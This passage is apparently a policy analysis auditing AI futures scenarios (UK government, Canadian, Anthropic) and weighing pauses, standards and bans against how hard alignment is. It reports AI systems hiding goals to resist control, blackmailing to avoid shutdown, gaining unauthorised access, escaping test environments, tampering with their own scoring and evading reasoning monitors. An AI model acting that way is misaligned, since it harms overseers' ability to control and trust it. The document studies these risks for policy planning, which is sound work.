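The exercises differ on relations between the United States and China, but almost none of them envisage lasting trust. RAND's The Corked Bottle includes a treaty, but verification is patchy and both sides cheat. Sullivan and Feldman allow for an agreement on mutual restraint but expect it to be fragile, and even in their calmest worlds the two countries compete to spread their systems abroad. CNAS says rivalry and the need for coordination will exist "in a state of constant tension", which policymakers must manage because they cannot resolve it. Licensed Utopia, the Centre for Future Generations' ending in which a treaty licenses developers, is a partial exception.

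There is good reason to expect rivalry to last, since it predates AI and the official language is not conciliatory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the intensity of the rivalry could depend on how much danger both governments think they share, which scenario authors can vary. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race with game theory and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. Sullivan and Feldman, reasoning informally, also think a deal between the two countries would be more viable if superintelligence were easy to copy, because both would fear rogue states and terrorists getting it.

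On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still only a proposal, and RAND's interviewees were sceptical that international frameworks could overcome national interests and keep up with the technology.

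Even so, a country that most of these exercises would treat as a follower is setting the agenda, and none of their futures would lead a reader to expect that. An official preparing for the G20 would want at least three futures: both powers sign and comply, both sign and one cheats, or neither signs and a group of other countries goes ahead alone. The Corked Bottle comes close to the second. The official would have to write new scenarios for the other two.

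## A worked audit: the UK government's 2026 scenarios

A British official preparing for the G20 would probably start with the government's own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in June 2026. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants it to be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government, and 13 departments and agencies took part in the workshops. An assumption in this set is therefore likely to turn up in several ministries' plans.

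The set is also unusually easy to audit because each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, and outsiders can do calculations with those scores.

### Six axes and five futures

For each of six critical uncertainties, the UK Government authors describe the lowest and highest outcomes they find plausible for 2030:

| Axis | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
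| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and closed models far outperform open ones | Many companies and countries compete, and open models are about as capable as closed ones |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy, with wide access and autonomy |
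| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but states agree on shared standards for AI |

The scores are relative to mid-2026. A 1 on capability still means AI substantially better than it was then, and a 1 on adoption still means widespread use.

A high score on the radar charts is not always good news, which is easy to forget. The online text accompanying the charts calls one future "comparatively weaker in Displacement", although its low score means that AI replaces few workers. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly describes each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

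The authors combine the axes into five futures:

- In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and the stock market marks down AI companies. AI spreads through the economy about as fast as electricity did in the early 20th century.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, because conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power. Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, businesses adopt them cheaply, and attackers outpace defenders.
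- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise most tasks. About half of businesses adopt it, allies agree on safety standards, and the economy booms.
- In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and firms replace staff on a large scale. British unemployment reaches the level of a recession while the profits go abroad.
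- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. During an arms race, the leading system gains control of critical infrastructure while concealing its goal of resisting human control.

### How 32 combinations became five

The 2026 edition reports using the same method as the first, which GO-Science developed in 2023 and published in 2025. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

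The first cut removed 19 of 32 combinations, or 59%, almost exactly the share that the Centre for Future Generations removed with its rules. The Centre published those rules, but the GO-Science methodology chapter doesn't list the 19 combinations that the team removed or the eight that lost the vote. Readers can see only which outcomes the experts thought fitted together. For example, the experts linked poor safety with both weak and strong AI, because weak AI might come from many developers who are hard to regulate, and strong AI might advance faster than safety work.

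The 2026 edition takes labour displacement out of the adoption axis and makes it a sixth axis, moves constraints such as computing power into capability, and changes some names, including "safety" to "security". It also rewrites all the evidence and narratives. Six axes with two extremes each would make 64 combinations, but the edition describes no new round of elimination or new vote. Four of the five futures have a close predecessor, so experts' choices in 2023 still shape the set.

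The earlier scores make the changes visible:

| First edition | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Closest 2026 future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off, in part |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
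| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth for balance, because GO-Science had deliberately left out any largely favourable future. To make room, the set merges two futures with very advanced AI into one.

### Checking the scores

These are the 2026 scores, as the authors print them beside each narrative:

| Future | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
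|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An auditor should check such numbers against the rest of the document before using them. The web page and the UK Government PDF have the same scores beside the narratives. The written descriptions of the charts mostly match these scores to within a point, but they put security in Slow Burn at around 5 rather than 4, and cooperation in Augmented Growth at around 4 rather than 5.

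Slow Burn's distribution score is more clearly inconsistent. Annex C, which compares the two editions, says the score rose from 1 to 2, but the narrative heading gives 3 and the chart description gives around 3. The better reading is 3, since two of the three places support it.

Transformation Economy's score of 1 on cooperation doesn't fit the axis, where a 1 should mean militarised rivalry, conflict and broken supply chains. Its narrative is milder. Countries such as Britain depend on foreign technology, run trade deficits in it and have little leverage in negotiations. Take-Off also scores 1, but its arms race is as tense as the Cold War. A 2 or 3 would suit Transformation Economy better.

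The bottom of the capability scale is out of date, as the OECD's was. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has already ruled that out for mathematics. Other weaknesses at that level, such as difficulty with long, open-ended tasks, are more plausible.

### Which factors move together

In the 2026 glossary, the authors say that axes of uncertainty should be independent of each other. The scores allow a rough test. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For capability and labour displacement, the calculation goes like this:

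1. The average capability score is 2.6 and the average displacement score is 3.
2. Subtracting the averages gives −1.6, −1.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.4 for capability, and −2, 0, −1, 1 and 2 for displacement.
3. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 8.
4. The squares of the capability differences add up to 11.2, and those of the displacement differences to 10. The square root of 11.2 × 10 is about 10.58.
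5. The correlation is 8 ÷ 10.58, or 0.76.

The table gives the same calculation for all 15 pairs of axes. Its last column shows the expected relationship between the two axes in each pair, according to the notes in Annex B.

| Pair of axes | Correlation | Link the authors describe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and labour displacement | +0.76 | Rise together |
| Labour displacement and cooperation | −0.76 | None |
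| Adoption and labour displacement | +0.73 | Rise together |
| Security and cooperation | +0.69 | Rise together |
| Security and labour displacement | −0.67 | Rise together |
| Capability and adoption | +0.67 | Rise together |
| Capability and distribution | −0.64 | Move in opposite directions |
| Distribution and adoption | −0.51 | Rise together |
| Distribution and labour displacement | −0.43 | None |
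| Distribution and cooperation | +0.34 | Move in opposite directions |
| Capability and security | −0.33 | Move in opposite directions |
| Capability and cooperation | −0.29 | Move in opposite directions |
| Adoption and cooperation | −0.28 | Rise together |
| Distribution and security | −0.18 | Move in opposite directions |
| Security and adoption | −0.04 | Rise together |

These numbers describe five scenarios that a team chose partly for contrast, so they are not evidence that better AI will replace more workers. They are also fragile. Leaving out Take-Off changes the correlation between capability and security from −0.33 to +0.69. Changing Slow Burn's distribution score to the 2 in Annex C moves the correlation between capability and distribution from −0.64 to −0.47.

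The comparison table in an earlier section marks all the UK axes as varied because no two always move together, but several are partly linked. Many of these links are deliberate. The authors expect more capable AI to replace more workers and security to need international agreement. In eight of the 13 pairs of axes where they describe a link, the scores move as expected.

In four pairs, the scores go the other way. The paper argues that secure AI will displace more workers, since firms can give it more autonomy and supervise it less, but in its scenarios displacement is greatest where AI is least secure. It also predicts that accessible open models will help adoption, yet the scenario with the most open market has only the fourth-highest adoption score. The paper hedges most of these links, and a single scenario can reasonably depart from a general tendency. Still, anyone who infers the paper's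 theory from the scenarios alone will get part of it backwards.

Job displacement and international cooperation have a correlation of −0.76, as strong as any in the set, and the government's report gives no reason for it. Both scenarios with mass displacement have the lowest cooperation score. A Treasury team that wanted to negotiate an international tax on AI profits to pay for retraining would find no scenario in which many people lose their jobs and governments are willing to make deals.

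The correlation of 0.69 understates how closely security and cooperation are related. In four of the five futures, their scores are within one point of each other. The exception is Transformation Economy, which has a 4 on security and the doubtful 1 on cooperation. The correlation would be 0.84 if that 1 were a 2, and 0.94 if it were a 3.

### What the five futures leave out

Six axes with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the set contains five of them. The omission is less serious than it sounds, because many combinations are only one point apart.

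Counting pairs of scores is a fairer way to measure coverage. Each of the 15 pairs of axes can take 25 pairs of scores, so there are 375 pairs of scores, and each future covers 15 of them. No two of the UK futures have the same score on more than one axis, so they never cover the same pair twice. Together the five futures cover 75 pairs, or 20%, the most that five futures can.

The futures are therefore spread as widely as this measure allows, but no two differ on just one axis. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI but differ on all five other axes. If a policy works in Augmented Growth and fails in Transformation Economy, officials can't tell from the scores whether the cause is market concentration, job losses or a lack of cooperation.

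The most important uncovered combination is very capable AI that people can control. Take-Off is the only future with a 5 on capability, and it also has the worst possible security score. If a plan to let AI run part of the benefits system fails in Take-Off, the reason could be that AI is so capable or that it is secretly working against its operators. The main argument for making controllability its own axis is that it would separate these two explanations.

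The first edition separated capability from safety to some extent. Its two futures with a 5 on capability scored 1 and 4 on safety. According to the 2026 edition, these were merged because they overlapped, and the 4 was lowered to a 1 to reflect the main themes more accurately. The 4 was generous, since even in the safer future, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate in all its uses. But correcting the score removed the only contrast of this kind.

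The merger also removed two other contrasts. One of the old futures combined very advanced AI with open models (5 on access) and low adoption (2 on use). In the 2026 set, distribution is 5 only where capability is 1, and adoption is at least 4 wherever capability is 3 or higher. The one future with strong open models also has a security score of 2. Like the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the UK set has no future in which powerful open models do little harm, though the omission came about differently.

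High cooperation also appears only once, in Augmented Growth, alongside excellent security. According to the paper, poor security could push states to cooperate, and earlier incidents did so in this scenario. By 2030, however, the danger has mostly passed. No scenario shows how an agreement holds up while AI systems are still causing serious harm, which an official working on the Manchester Compact would want to know.

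### Findings built into the design

The most important stated assumption in every scenario is that the UK government does nothing new, which leaves departments free to add their own policies. GO-Science called this approach "policy off" and admitted that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030.

The constant is narrower than it sounds. Existing British law appears to stay in force, since legal liability slows adoption in Slow Burn. Other governments can still act, and in Take-Off the US government forms a partnership with the leading American companies and China nationalises its AI sector.

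The UK scenarios also break their own rule once. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have established shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so it has already helped to agree an international policy in the most favourable future of the set. An official who used this scenario to test a proposal for such standards would find them already in place.

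One of the key findings is that AI could cause serious and even existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios can illustrate the harm, but they can't show that intervention would prevent it, because they all leave out British intervention. That would require two versions of the same future, one with a policy and one without. The claim depends instead on the research and the experts. GO-Science reported that most of the experts it spoke to thought policy would be needed to reduce the risks. They may well be right, but their view was a reason for designing the scenarios this way, so the scenarios don't independently support it.

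The finding also refers to government in general, while the scenarios leave out intervention only by the UK government. In Take-Off, governments are already intervening heavily, and some of that intervention feeds the arms race. Officials should read the unemployment in Transformation Economy with the same care, as what might happen if ministers did nothing new while jobs disappeared.

Three other findings follow from the definitions of the axes. The first is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, but even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than in 2026. The second is that adoption will keep growing, but the lowest adoption score already allows for widespread use. The third is that global competition will continue, and it persists even at the top of the cooperation axis. All three are sensible expectations, but they are presented as themes that recur across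 the scenarios, when the axis definitions made them almost certain to recur.

A fourth finding contradicts the Open Frontier scenario. The authors expect the frontier of AI to remain highly concentrated up to 2030, but in that scenario many companies and nations compete there. They say that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of their work, but this finding amounts to judging Open Frontier less likely.

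GO-Science handled such expectations better in the first edition. It listed "more certain" drivers of change, such as growing capabilities and worsening disinformation, that readers could assume were in the background of all five futures. The 2026 edition has no comparable list, but some of its general assumptions are in Annex B, under "Further considerations on enablers". GO-Science assumes there that regulation, major redistribution or a public backlash has not stopped AI from taking its course in any of the futures. For the futures with high adoption and displacement, it also assumes that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. In Take-Off, the United States delays that access by several months but does not end it. A department that buys American AI for a critical service would want to test a complete cut-off, and would have to use the report's separate guidance on shocks.

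### The authors' own limitations

The first edition had modest caveats. GO-Science wrote it quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that it might have missed evidence and that parts would soon be out of date. The 2026 authors give six limitations:

- The axes do not focus on effects on society, such as loneliness or inequality, although the narratives discuss some of them.
- Shortages of computing power, data, energy or infrastructure could hold back AI use in many futures.
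- The authors generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, which might not happen.
- They concentrate on job losses and say less about job quality and security.
- Trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it leads to government intervention, which is out of scope.
- METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, one of their sources on capability, does not directly measure messier kinds of work.

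The limitation on adoption is the most useful because it is candid and the scores support it. Capability and adoption have a correlation of 0.67, and none of the scenarios combines strong AI with low adoption. The paper says such a future could result from restricted access, law, regulation, culture and the way organisations work, and might have fewer job losses than its level of capability suggests. An official could use that passage as a brief for a sixth scenario.

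The list of limitations omits three features of the scenarios. Very capable AI always comes with the worst security, strong open models appear only when progress is slow, and the 2026 set lost a contrast between two futures with very advanced AI. These features may matter more to a policy test than some of the listed limitations, and a reader can find them only by comparing the scenarios' scores.

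The new labour displacement axis is a real improvement. It is meant to separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects jobs. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 on adoption, but they score 2 and 5 respectively on displacement. An employment department can therefore compare two economies that use AI about equally widely but differ greatly in how much it displaces workers.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios, and the 2026 edition includes its work as a case study. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline, reasoning that what matters for the health service is how the country deploys, governs and benefits from AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

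Treating capability as given is reasonable, and looks more so after the progress of late 2026. But the department also wanted to explore uncertainty about the depth of AI adoption, and the three futures it kept barely differ on this, scoring 4, 5 and 4. The two it dropped were the only ones with lower scores. Dropping Open Frontier also removed the only future in which open-weight models match closed ones, which was the best test case for a hospital that wants to run a cheap, capable model on its own servers. The department could have kept its baseline and still tested slow adoption by writing a future in which AI is highly capable but most hospitals barely use it.

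## How hard it is to align AI

The UK set has no future in which people control the most capable AI, so an official can't use it to see how a policy would do if alignment turned out to be easy. Most other sets have the same gap, because they describe how well alignment went but don't specify how hard it was.

Alignment difficulty is a fact about the technology. It is the amount of work needed to align a system of a given ability, and for some systems no amount may be enough. Alignment effort is how much time, money and talent companies and governments choose to spend on that work, and whether they choose to wait for it to finish. Alignment outcome is whether the systems they build behave as intended.

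A bad outcome doesn't show how hard it is to align AI. An AI system could escape control because a company skipped a step that works or because no such step exists, and more effort would have prevented the escape only in the first case.

Forecasts often combine the difficulty of alignment and the effort put into it in one number. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", which is partly a view about difficulty. If alignment were impossible, extra research would not lower the risk, and the only way to lower it would be not to build the systems.

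*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, uses a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company. At the steam-engine level, developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. The Apollo level, named after the Moon programme, is a far larger undertaking. An even harder level is named after P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

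Most scenario sets vary the outcome of alignment and attribute it to something other than difficulty. The UK's security axis records how often AI evades control, and the Centre for Future Generations' "scalable alignment" factor records whether developers have found a method that works. The endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether the leading company slows down. In RAND's The AGI Coup, AI escapes control while companies race, and in the UK's Take-Off it does so during an arms race, at the highest level of capability. These explanations are plausible, but they leave difficulty the same throughout each set. The sets therefore show that haste can be dangerous but include no future in which haste does no harm or caution makes no difference.

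### The Canadian exercise

Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to varying difficulty. They set out their futures in a background paper, and participants discussed them in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The report followed in 2026. It uses three variables:

- Capability gain has five possible paths to 2030: a stall, a plateau, continued fast progress, acceleration to AGI, and exponential growth to artificial superintelligence (ASI).
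- Controllability is high if people can reliably make AI do what they intend, and low if they can't.
- The number of actors is how many developers are at the frontier: many, a few (such as one each in the United States and China), or one.

Five paths, two levels of control and three numbers of actors make 30 combinations, from which the authors chose five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Main danger | Response |
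|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026 | Yes | Misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Ahead of people on many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more ASIs | Yes | War between the powers that own them | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
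| Hyperpower | One ASI | Yes | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make the ASI serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs | No | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent uncontrollable ASI |

The authors skipped AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately, once developers run many copies of an AGI at higher speed. They kept AI mostly controllable in the two futures with weaker AI because they think weaker systems are easier to control, and because people adopt controllable AI more, which increases misuse and dependence. They included controllable superintelligence, though they consider it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

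As a result, readers can compare Hyperpower with a Rogue ASI built by a single developer. The AI is equally capable in both, but people can control it only in Hyperpower.

Even so, controllability is an outcome with several causes. In Rogue ASI, a vastly superior intelligence proves very difficult to control, but reckless developers also outcompete cautious ones who had built safer, more limited systems. Better coordination might have prevented that disaster. In Hypercompetition, control takes constant vigilance, and an uncontrollable ASI is still easier to build than a controllable one. Alignment is therefore hard in this future too, although people manage it, and no future contains a superintelligence that is easy to align.

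In the scenarios, people completely lose control only of superintelligent AI. Precarious Precipice includes accidents with agents that are not fully reliable, but no scenario has AI of roughly today's ability that people cannot control. This gap matters more since 2026, when Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, as the company describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

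The difficulty of alignment can also reverse the advice on whether to concentrate control of AI. One workshop participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands, and the priority recommendations favour distributed control. This makes sense if people can control the AI, since a single owner could become a tyrant. But if they can't, each additional developer increases the chance that someone builds a rogue system.

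All three superintelligence scenarios call for international cooperation, but states' willingness to cooperate is not one of the axes. The political and geopolitical context appears only in the list of other variables readers may want to explore. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they did not limit their proposals to what is politically feasible now. They argue that a crisis can suddenly make new policies acceptable, as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 did. They also argue that other governments can prepare agreements for the AI powers to join later.

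That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it doesn't show what happens if the powers refuse. Their willingness to sign an agreement probably also depends on how hard they think alignment is. A government that expects to control superintelligence has something to gain from building it first, while one that expects to lose control has little reason to race and much more reason to sign. Some participants thought humanity's shared interest in surviving could motivate an agreement to prevent Rogue ASI. The group discussing a US-controlled ASI considered that its owner might pretend to destroy the system and keep using it in secret.

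Some of the proposed measures would be useful even without an agreement. A country can isolate critical networks from the internet, stockpile resources, keep paper copies of essential knowledge and plan for a long internet shutdown. These steps would help people endure a crisis, though the authors doubt that anyone could stop an ASI once it can outthink humanity.

The exercise has already entered Canadian policy debate. A policy brief from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) says the exercise concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The exercise actually concluded that governments should prepare for a full range of futures that includes this possibility. It also used mainly extreme scenarios, because these are more challenging and more neglected, so the number of scenarios with superintelligence is not evidence that superintelligence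 is likely.

### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats difficulty itself as the unknown. In March 2023 the company described a spectrum from very easy to impossible, divided it into three cases and gave itself a different job in each:

- In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely enough. These include training on human ratings of a model's answers and training a model against a written set of principles. Anthropic would speed up beneficial uses and might turn to misuse, job losses and shifts in power.
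- In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks and find safer ways to train powerful systems.
- In the pessimistic case, nobody can control systems broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and sound the alarm. If safety were not quite impossible, it might put its efforts into safety research and stopping AI progress in the meantime.

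Anthropic warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It therefore proposed to act as though it might be in the pessimistic case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It favoured a portfolio of research and expected its work to matter most in the intermediate case.

The three cases focus on what Anthropic should do and barely cover its competitors. Sounding the alarm works only if governments and other companies respond, much as the Canadian responses work only if states cooperate. This omission mattered later. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, mainly because the risk depends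 on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a coordinated way for developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. They were responding to AI's growing role in building AI. In May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Irish Times (2026).

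In August, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which requires governments and industry to agree on something they can verify. By then it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and some of its riskier testing. Since 2023, the company has moved from a rule it would apply alone towards one its competitors would share. It has not said which of the three cases is true.

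### What a pause, a standard and a ban are worth

A policy's value can change completely depending on how hard it is to align AI. The comparison below covers a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, a safety standard that developers must meet before they continue, and a ban on superintelligence.

| Policy | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Delays the benefits | Decisive if six months is enough to finish the work | Delays the disaster |
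| Safety standard | Cheap to meet, and catches careless developers | Forces every developer to do the necessary work | False comfort if the tests are weak, in effect a ban if they are sound |
| Ban | Gives up large benefits, but still prevents misuse of superintelligence | Safe, but costs more than necessary | Prevents disaster if states comply |

Suppose a company will finish a dangerous new system in 12 months. If aligning it takes eight months of work, a six-month pause is unnecessary. If it takes 15 months, the pause gives researchers the three extra months they need. If it takes ten years, they will still need another eight and a half years when the pause ends. By itself, the extra time changes the outcome only if the work takes between 12 and 18 months. But researchers might also use the pause to find out that the work will take ten years, and governments might use it to agree on a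 longer one.

These figures assume that developers spend the pause on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. The figures also assume that researchers can do the work on existing models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. If that is still true for the hardest problems, pausing too early would delay some of the safety work too.

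A safety standard is most valuable when alignment is moderately hard. Some developers would do the work anyway, but others would cut corners, and a standard removes the advantage of doing so. When alignment is very hard, a standard's value depends on how good its tests are. A system that behaves well only when watched could pass a behavioural test, and governments and customers would then trust it more. If the tests could detect this behaviour, no developer would pass, and companies would press governments to weaken the standard.

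A ban depends most on whether other countries comply. If they do and alignment is very hard, a ban is the best of the three policies, and it need not mean stagnation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest in a footnote that a deliberately imposed plateau below AGI would be hard to maintain but could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than one that came about by itself. If alignment is easy, a ban would give up the exponential growth in their Hyperpower scenario, but it would also prevent the tyranny in that scenario. Easy alignment removes the danger of rogue AI, but a tyrant could still use a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner.

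Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend preventing AGI and superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which makes their ban a pause of unknown length. They also argue that governments should prepare for every scenario now, because the burden is modest compared with the stakes. That is true of building the ability to stop development, but the losses from actually stopping could be enormous if alignment is easy.

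### Whether recent evidence narrows the range

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from that May. Simple changes to training also cut one type of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to nearly zero in the tests. Leike admits that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, but estimates that this explains little of the improvement.

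Leike also argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. They could check such a model, because alignment research is their own field. A commenter on the essay objected that human science corrects itself because independent researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

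A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that alignment is easier than expected because developers can survive many failures and learn from them, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. This is a good argument about today's systems. It extends to superintelligence only if the first serious failure is survivable, and in the Rogue ASI scenario it isn't.

Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, but thinks this is weak evidence about more capable ones, because people can still read what today's models do and spot the faults. Early in 2024 he had put probabilities on three ways that training could cause catastrophic misalignment:

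- Misalignment arises from the initial training on huge amounts of text. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- Later training, which rewards success, brings out a misaligned character that the model has learned to imitate. He gave this 10–15%.
- Long training on tasks such as running a business teaches a model to seek power and hide its goals. He gave this 20–25% and still considers it the most worrying, since developers have done little such training.

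So the evidence has lowered one estimate, and it was the smallest. Experience so far says much less about the danger Hubinger fears most.

Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In March, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judged that more capable models were also better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) illustrates how hard such progress is to measure. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, in many of which behaving well has drawbacks. Most models got near-perfect scores for avoiding some bad behaviours, including deliberate underperformance, which could mean either that they behave well or that the scenarios were too easy.

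After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. These are setbacks for the auditing method behind Leike's best evidence, but they don't show that alignment is very hard.

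An experiment by Anthropic separates the effort put into alignment from its difficulty unusually well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat by earning the reward without doing the task. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. In the spring, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. For systems of current ability, then, careful training makes a large difference, which fits alignment being easy or moderately hard better than it being very hard.

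The same may not hold for much more capable systems. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning. He says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

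Theory has not settled how hard alignment is either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents simplified mathematical models in which catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees, but it does not show that such cases are likely.

Scenario authors therefore have some grounds for holding the difficulty of alignment fixed when they write about AI that people can still check, but much weaker grounds when they write about superintelligence. Several of them assume a single difficulty for superintelligence without saying so. Hubinger wants researchers to study long-horizon training next, using models deliberately made misaligned. If researchers inspected the internal workings of models trained for months on running businesses and found that they had stayed honest, it would be less plausible that alignment is very hard. If the models had learned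 to hide their goals, a six-month pause would look much too short.

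## What governments and the public will do

A pause, safety standard or ban works only if a government can carry it out. To enforce a six-month pause, officials need staff who can tell whether a company is still training, the legal power to stop it, and the ability to act before the six months end. None of the exercises compared above varies this capacity, known as state capacity. None varies public opinion either, although voters may decide whether a government attempts such a policy.

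State capacity is different from political will. One government may be able to regulate AI but prefer not to, while another may want to but employ nobody who can judge a safety test. Both look passive in a scenario, but hiring engineers would help only the second.

### How scenarios hold the state constant

Some scenario sets hold state capacity fixed by leaving policy out. The UK set excludes new UK policy so that officials can insert their own. An official who inserts a licensing scheme for AI developers has to decide how well it would run, and can easily picture it working as written.

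*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that the UK scenarios focus more on possible worlds than on what government must be able to do in them. The paper instead starts from a library of possible AI crises and derives a register of the capabilities government would need. It sums up the state's part as four tasks: verifying what developers tell officials, compelling developers to comply, receiving reports and acting on them. Every crisis in the library fits at least two of the UK's five futures, so a department could use the paper and the scenarios together.

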